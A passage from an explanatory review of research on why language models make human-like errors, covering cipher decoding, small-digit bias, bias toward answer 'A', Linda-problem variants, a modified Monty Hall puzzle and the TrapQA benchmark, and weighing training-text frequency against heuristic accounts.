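The shift of 3 is both the most common of these shifts in text and the smallest, so its advantage on English could come from its frequency or from being easier. The nonsense words help to separate the two explanations. Counting three places should be easier than counting nine for any word, yet GPT-4o decoded nonsense no better with a shift of 3 than with the others. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the encoded forms of some English words. That would explain why the advantage disappears on nonsense, whereas more practice with the whole task should have helped there too. But each cell has only 25 texts, so a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to three texts.

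GPT-4o wrote out its letter mappings when decoding but not when encoding, which probably explains much of the difference between those tasks. When Musawi and Lu told it to write a complete table of letter substitutions first, its usable tables were all correct. But it still got only 10% of the English texts right with a shift of 6 and 2% with a shift of 9, averaged over encoding and decoding. The errors must have come largely from applying the table.

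Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, included ciphers in a study of how to write better instructions for models. They tested 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words when given a short instruction to reason step by step. The reasoning model o3-mini, also from OpenAI, decoded between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting.

A score of 98.4% means ten errors in 625 words, too few for a large general gap between common and rare shifts. But all the words came from the most probable of the five groups that Prabhakar and colleagues used. The output prior helps with such words, and o1 also showed no gap on ciphers except when the answers were less probable. The result therefore doesn't show that o3-mini would decode nonsense equally well at every shift.

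For the largest models without reasoning training, better instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that their instructions reminded models to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. Instructions could also lower scores. For example, when the prompt told o3-mini to choose a strategy first, it scored only 24.6% at its highest reasoning effort, which the researchers attribute to answers in the wrong format. Even this 2026 study used models several generations older than the current ones, so it gives no direct evidence about the latest systems.

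### What a smaller gap means

On the Bayesian argument, reasoning reduces errors by making the likelihood less noisy. The prior may stay the same, but it is less likely to change the answer. A gap can almost disappear from the accuracy scores while remaining in the model's probabilities, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a wrong answer is 50 times as common in text as the right one. On the common version of a task, the model's evidence favours the right answer by 1,000 to 1, and on the rare version by 20 to 1. Reasoning then makes the evidence 100 times as strong on both. If the model picks between the two answers at random according to their probabilities, its accuracy is:

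| | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning, wrong answer 50 times as common | 95% | 29% |
| After reasoning, wrong answer 50 times as common | 99.95% | 98% |
| After reasoning, wrong answer 5,000 times as common | 95% | 29% |

The evidence is 50 times stronger on the common version in every row, a constant difference of 3.9 in log-odds. In the second row, the scores differ by only about two percentage points because both are near 100%. Making the right answer less probable brings back the original gap. McCoy and colleagues found this pattern with o1, which did equally well on shifts of 12 and 13 until the messages became improbable. Real reasoning may not strengthen the evidence equally on both versions. If it helps more on the rare one, the difference in log-odds also shrinks.

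Reasoning training could also make a task less rare. If developers train a model on large numbers of puzzles, these may include ciphers or unusual sorting orders that seldom appear on web pages. A count in C4 would then underestimate how often such tasks appeared in the model's training. A smaller performance gap between the common and rare versions would agree with the frequency account, since their training frequencies would have become more equal.

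The heuristic account is about procedures that lead to systematic errors, so equal accuracy on common and rare versions of a task does not support it. Equal accuracy suggests that the model has learned a reusable procedure, but a procedure that decodes every shift correctly is just the right method for the task. A model could use a sound general method and still write "own" for "owl" because of the prior, or it could have a biased shortcut that reasoning usually corrects. In either case, reasoning training would reduce errors.

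The remaining errors are more informative than the size of the gap. If they still tend towards common answers, as o1's lower accuracy on improbable messages suggests they might, the prior is probably still influencing the model. Errors would support the heuristic account only if they followed a cue when the common answer was different. Most of these cipher and sorting tasks contain no misleading cue, so even if task frequency had no effect on them, that would not show how the same model comes to anchor on a number.

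## What has been found for numbers, answer letters, the Linda problem and familiar associations

Four other tendencies are better evidence about human-looking errors than ciphers and sorting tasks are: writing too many small digits, guessing "A" on multiple-choice tests, getting the Linda problem wrong, and following a familiar association that the question rules out.

### Too many small digits

A preference for particular digits separates rounding from frequency better than counting 29 items as 30 does. In many real collections of numbers, such as populations and financial records, far more numbers begin with a small digit than with a large one. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

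P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many real-world datasets, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. If training text has the same pattern, the frequency account predicts that an unsure model will write too many 1s. Rounding would instead produce mostly extra 0s and some extra 5s.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted the digits in a 22.4-terabyte public collection of text for training open models and found that their frequencies closely followed Benford's law. They then gave six open models seven kinds of maths problem, with over 1,000 questions of each kind. They chose the questions so that the digits 0 to 9 were equally common in the right answers, so an unbiased model should use each digit about 10% of the time.

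All the models wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. The skew was stronger in the errors. Across Mistral's wrong answers, the first incorrect digit closely followed Benford's law.

The direction of these errors is better explained by frequency than by rounding, but the errors could have another cause. Benford's law also describes the results of many calculations, because products of varied numbers tend to begin with small digits. A model that made a mistake in a multiplication could write a wrong number beginning with 1 without a bias toward that digit.

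A simpler task avoids this problem. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to double the last number in a list, so it first had to copy that number. The model wrongly gave 1.81 as the last number in a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, but correctly gave 1.05 when the list ended in 8.51 and 1.05. In general, it was much more accurate when it had to copy a 1 or 2 than an 8 or 9.

Shao and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the models. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and small digits gained their advantage mostly in the last few. Some individual units in those layers, called neurons, each raise the probability of one particular digit. The total strength of these preferences for each digit across a whole model correlated at 0.949 with how common the digit is in the text collection. But that correlation is based on at most ten digits, so any preference that declined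 steadily from small digits to large ones would give a high value.

The researchers then switched off the 0.01% of neurons most specific to the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. The models wrote fewer 1s, and some mistakes disappeared. For example, a model that had solved 366k = 5856 as k = 161 now gave the correct answer, 16. But overall accuracy hardly changed, moving by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points across four models and four tasks. On questions about roots, switching off the neurons corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, so about 5.8% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong.

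These neurons evidently cause many of the extra 1s. Either the extra 1s explain few of the errors, or this crude edit creates about as many errors as it removes. Shao and colleagues make no causal claim about the training text, because testing one would require changing the digits during training. Frequency still explains the direction of the errors better than rounding, which would not favour 1 over 9.

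### How models store word frequency

Other researchers have found components that adjust a model's output for word frequency in general. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. The prediction head is the last component of such a model and turns its final internal state into word probabilities. In GPT-2, this component adds a fixed vector, b, to the state. Each word also has a vector, w, and the log-odds of one word against another are:

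log-odds = h · (w₁ − w₂) + b · (w₁ − w₂)

Here h is the rescaled state after the model has read the text, so the first term depends on the prompt. The second term is the same for every prompt, so it has the form that the narrow frequency account requires.

When Kobayashi and colleagues removed b, the models gave common words less probability and rare words more. They measured the mismatch between the models' average predictions and word frequencies in the training text, where 0 means no mismatch. Removing b raised the mismatch from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 but only to 0.17 in the two largest, so larger models must make most of the adjustment for word frequency elsewhere.

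Further training can change this fixed term. After the researchers tuned the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the rank correlation between the score that b gives each word and the word's frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. A fixed preference in a chatbot could therefore come partly from its tuning data.

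In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of a small Pythia model with token frequencies in The Pile, its training text. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions came to those frequencies, as we would expect from the Bayesian argument.

To find neurons that shift predictions according to token frequency, Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron in the last layer at its average value and recorded how the predictions changed. They then cancelled the part of the change that followed token frequency. This removed much of the effect for some neurons, which they called token frequency neurons.

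Surprisingly, one of these neurons brought the predictions closer to token frequencies by making common tokens less probable and rare ones more probable. Stolfo and colleagues infer that, on average, the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency in the training text warrants. If so, this neuron partly corrects the model's excess preference for common tokens.

Neither experiment tested a cognitive bias. The researchers measured frequency across the whole vocabulary, where the largest differences are between common words like "the" and rare words like "waffle". To connect these components with biased judgements, someone would have to edit them while a model counted a list or answered the Linda problem. The edit described in *On the Tip of the Tongue* came closest, but it rarely corrected a wrong answer.

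### Guessing "A"

A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may always guess the same letter. A language model that does this could be following a similar strategy, or it could be assigning that letter a higher probability as text.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured the probabilities that models give to the four answer letters when the prompt contains no question. Each option was just the word "choice", so no letter was better than another. They repeated the prompt with the letters in all 24 possible orders, and every model tested preferred "A" wherever it appeared. This is close to a direct measurement of an output prior, although it comes from the models and not from counts of training text.

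The researchers then tested GPT-2 on MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. GPT-2 answered nearly every question correctly when the right answer was A and almost none otherwise. Its overall score was 23.1%, which equals the share of questions with A as the right answer, averaged across subjects. A is the least common right answer in MMLU and D is the most common, at 27.0%, so always choosing A is a poor strategy for this test, and the model can't have learned it from the answer key.

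To measure the effect in the other models, Moore and colleagues made four versions of the test, each with the answers rearranged so that a different letter was never correct. A model that always chose A would score 0% on the version where A was never correct and about 33% on each of the others.

| Model | Right answer never A | Never B | Never C | Never D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
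| Llama 2 | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| SOLAR | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

Every model was least accurate when A was never the right answer, but the size of the effect varied a lot. In the two Llama models, accuracy did not depend significantly on which letter was right. Uncertainty alone can't explain this variation, because Llama 2 got fewer answers right than Mistral and still had a weaker bias towards A.

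Moore and colleagues also tried to remove the output prior. They put each letter into the prompt, as in "answer choice A is the", and measured the probability that the next word was "best". The scored word is the same for every letter, so a bias that came only from a preference for writing "A" should have disappeared.

The gap did not shrink in either model. In Mistral, accuracy was 10.7% on the version without A and 30.4% to 34.1% on the other three. The average gap was 21 points, about the same as the 20 points with the usual prompt. In SOLAR, the gap grew from 11 points to 23. Both models' results were close to the pattern expected from a model that always chooses A. They could also answer fewer questions without guessing in this format.

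Moore and colleagues conclude that the base rate of a letter already in the prompt can affect the next prediction. But in Mistral, accuracy no longer correlated with the letters' base rates, so Mistral's results probably had another cause. The letter A may be associated with the word "best" in text, for example because it is the top grade. A is also always the first option in MMLU, so a preference for the first position could contribute.

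The output prior almost completely explains GPT-2's answers to the usual prompt, and it explains part of the errors made by Mistral and SOLAR. It doesn't explain the bias that remains when the scored word is the same. Nobody in this study checked whether "A" is more common than "B" in comparable training text. The models were small and saw no worked examples, so the results may not apply to larger systems.

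### The Linda problem with new people

Several things could explain a model's answer to the Linda problem. The model might rank the options by how well they fit the description, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed people do. The description's words might be strongly associated with the words of the longer option. Or the model might have memorized the published problem, along with the wrong answer most people gave or the right answer that usually follows it.

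Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, generated new problems so the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The options are that he is a law enforcement worker, or that he is a law enforcement worker and participates in cultural preservation organisations. A second version replaced participating in these organisations with "learns to play the ukulele". In both versions, the shorter option must be at least as probable as the longer one.

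The researchers tested nine models on 400 such pairs. With no worked example, GPT-4o answered only the irrelevant version correctly in 360 pairs and only the fitting version correctly in five. For GPT-4 Turbo, the counts were 357 and seven. The difference was statistically significant in 51 of 54 combinations of model and prompt.

A fixed preference for the longer option can't explain this result, because both versions have a longer option and the models chose it far more often when it suited the person described. This is strong evidence that the models respond to how well the option fits the person, which is the cue that representativeness requires.

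However, a learned association between "cultural heritage" and "cultural preservation" would work in much the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to test details that fit a person but seldom appear near the words of the description. If those details misled a model just as often, word association would be a much less convincing explanation.

Worked examples greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4o. After one example, it answered only the irrelevant version correctly in 33 pairs and only the fitting version correctly in none. After three examples, the first count fell to one and the second stayed at zero. GPT-4o could evidently judge conjunctions correctly, but without an example it usually followed the cue.

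Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of naming a celebrity in the problem. One problem asks which is more likely: that Taylor Swift's first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets for the tour. Another version replaces her name with "Lauren". Of 100 such pairs, GPT-4o got 19 right only with the ordinary name and three right only with the celebrity's. The second option fits better with what a model has learned about Swift, so a cue can depend on facts learned from text. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for irrelevant details, because the paper's main text reports an effect throughout but its full results show a significant difference in only 19 of 54 combinations.

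### Remembering Linda herself

Testing whether the models memorized the published problem requires a different method. Jiang and colleagues gave the models a worked example before each of 500 new problems. The example was either the original Linda problem or the same kind of problem about someone called Bob. The new problems were the same in both cases.

| Model | Right only after the Linda example | Right only after the Bob example |
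|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 |
| Llama-3-70B | 253 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |

Most models did better after the Linda example. Llama-2-70B and GPT-4o showed no significant difference with this prompt, but both did better with the Linda example when the researchers asked them to reason step by step.

A general preference for common answers can't explain the advantage, because the models chose between the same answers in both conditions. The name probably helped them recognise a famous problem and recall the reasoning that usually accompanies it, so in this case memory made them less biased. Texts about Linda also complicate the imitation account, because they describe the common error and explain why it is wrong, and a model trained on them could repeat either the error or the explanation.

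Familiar wording can help in the same way. Jiang and colleagues asked models about faulty arguments such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." They also tested versions that dropped "all" and replaced "some" with "a subset of", which leaves the logic unchanged. With no worked example, GPT-4 Turbo judged only the usual wording correctly in 33 of 200 pairs, and only the new wording correctly in none. A good score on the standard version therefore overstates how reliably the model can judge such arguments.

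### A famous puzzle with the opposite answer

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight newer models on probability problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems that the researchers chose or wrote to mislead intuition. The best system, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on the second set.

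The researchers also compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions that told a different story but had the same mathematical structure. The models were almost always right about the famous versions, except on Simpson's paradox. Their performance fell by over 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some stronger models still recognised the original problem, so the drop may understate how much memory helps. But an unfamiliar story may also be harder to follow, which would make the drop larger for a reason other than memory.

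One problem avoids this ambiguity because its right answer is the opposite of the famous answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and one of the doors hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car.

In the new version by Avena and colleagues, the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep. There are three cases, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

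| Behind the chosen door | Chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should not switch. Several models still answered "switch".

The models could answer "switch", "not switch" or "equivalent". People who meet the original puzzle usually think that switching makes no difference, so a model that shared this bias would probably answer "equivalent". The models that wrongly answered "switch" were most likely repeating the published solution to the original puzzle without accounting for the changed rules.

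A model that remembers the Monty Hall puzzle favours "switch" only when a question resembles it, whereas a model with an output prior for "switch" favours it more generally. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same three options in a problem about changing trains or suppliers. If the model no longer preferred "switch", its earlier preference came from remembering the puzzle.

### Scientists and car washes

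Many models also make mistakes on questions that contain a familiar association but are not famous puzzles. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

On the heuristic account, the short distance cues the model to replace the question with an easier one about distance. On the frequency account, training text pairs short distances with walking so often that this association outweighs the mention of a car wash. The paper favours the frequency account. Its benchmark, TrapQA, contains 500 everyday questions, each with a tempting wrong option. One example is whether to bring a tractor to a mechanic who wants to inspect its drive belt.

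TrapQA also has 2,925 questions about scientists. Each gives two names and a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The models had no access to the web. These are their error rates:

| Model | Everyday questions | Scientists, less or no reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 2.50% | 3.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 11.76% | 10.26% |
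| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 23.90% | 6.22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.4% | 37.23% | 10.56% |

The ranking of the models is not very reliable, because Gemini helped write the scientist questions and GPT helped write the everyday ones. The differences within a row are more useful. Extra reasoning greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference for GPT and Gemini.

Lack of knowledge explains only some of the mistakes, because the models often knew the relevant facts but did not use them to compare the candidates. The researchers separately asked about the fact that should decide each scientist question, once for each candidate. With less reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

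### Whether frequency caused these errors

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a theorem meant to show how frequency could produce such errors. It treats a question as activating two possible paths to an answer, a shortcut and the correct one. Each path has a prior weight, π, that depends on how often its clue and task occur in training text. In simplified form, the theorem is:

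P(shortcut answer | prompt) / P(right answer | prompt) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(correct)] × C

C compares how strongly each path leads to its own answer, and the theorem assumes that C is at least 1. Therefore, if the shortcut is more common in training text, its answer is more probable.

Bayes' rule normally also includes a factor for how well the prompt supports each path. The theorem omits it by assuming that, once the prompt has brought up both paths, its content does not favor either one. In the car-wash question, the theorem therefore assumes that the words "car wash" do not favor the path that leads to driving. But the dispute is largely about how much that evidence affects a model's choice between the paths.

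The paper acknowledges that the assumption is a simplification and describes a weaker version. If the prompt can change the balance only by a limited factor, a large enough advantage in frequency will still win. For example, if "car wash" favours driving by 20 to 1, the shortcut would have to be more than 20 times as common as the correct path to win, all else being equal. Testing this would require both ratios, and the researchers had neither. They say that they did not measure the frequencies, because the training texts of these models are not public, and that they cannot identify frequency as the only cause of each error.

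They did check a simpler explanation, that models choose the more famous scientist. They estimated fame from the length, views and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of all questions but in only 45% to 57% of those the models got wrong. With less reasoning, Claude erred on 17% of questions when the wrong candidate was more famous and on 34% when the wrong candidate was not.

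This is good evidence that a general preference for famous names does not explain most of the errors. Fame could still make a name more probable as an answer. But a model also has more information about famous people, which makes them easier to rule out, and this may have hidden any preference for their names.

The researchers therefore suggest that the errors come from particular associations, such as between a scientist and an award. This is plausible but remains an inference until someone counts those associations in a training text. The tempting cues in the everyday questions came from a database of the words that people think of when they see another word, so people might be misled by the same cues. The errors could therefore reflect associations that people and models share, but the researchers did not give the questions to people.

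### Calling the same kind of error availability

The same error can look like an effect of training-text frequency to one researcher and like a human heuristic to another. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) studied Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In one example, they prompted it for a function that squares the sum of its inputs. Codex gave the function a suitable name, "square_sum", but its code squared each input and then added the results.

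Jones and Steinhardt based this test on the availability heuristic and concluded that Codex favours outputs that resemble frequent training examples. On that description, availability and the frequency account predict the same error. But people use the heuristic to judge how common something is, which Codex was not doing, and a preference for frequent code does not require a separate step like recall.

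Another of their experiments shows that frequency cannot explain every error of this kind. They placed an irrelevant function before each of 164 programming problems. When that function ended with the command "pass", which does nothing, Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 3.0%. The command appeared in 92.7% of its answers, compared with 9.7% without the irrelevant function. The command's frequency in training text was the same in both conditions, so the increase must have come from the prompt. Codex may have copied the command or treated the irrelevant function as an example to follow.

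Jones and Steinhardt used human biases to decide which failures to look for, and say that their method does not require understanding what happens inside the model. To show that availability is more than another name for frequency, a researcher would have to make the rarer kind of program easier for a model to produce without making it more common in training. If the model then produced that kind of program more often in other problems too, frequency alone would not explain the change.
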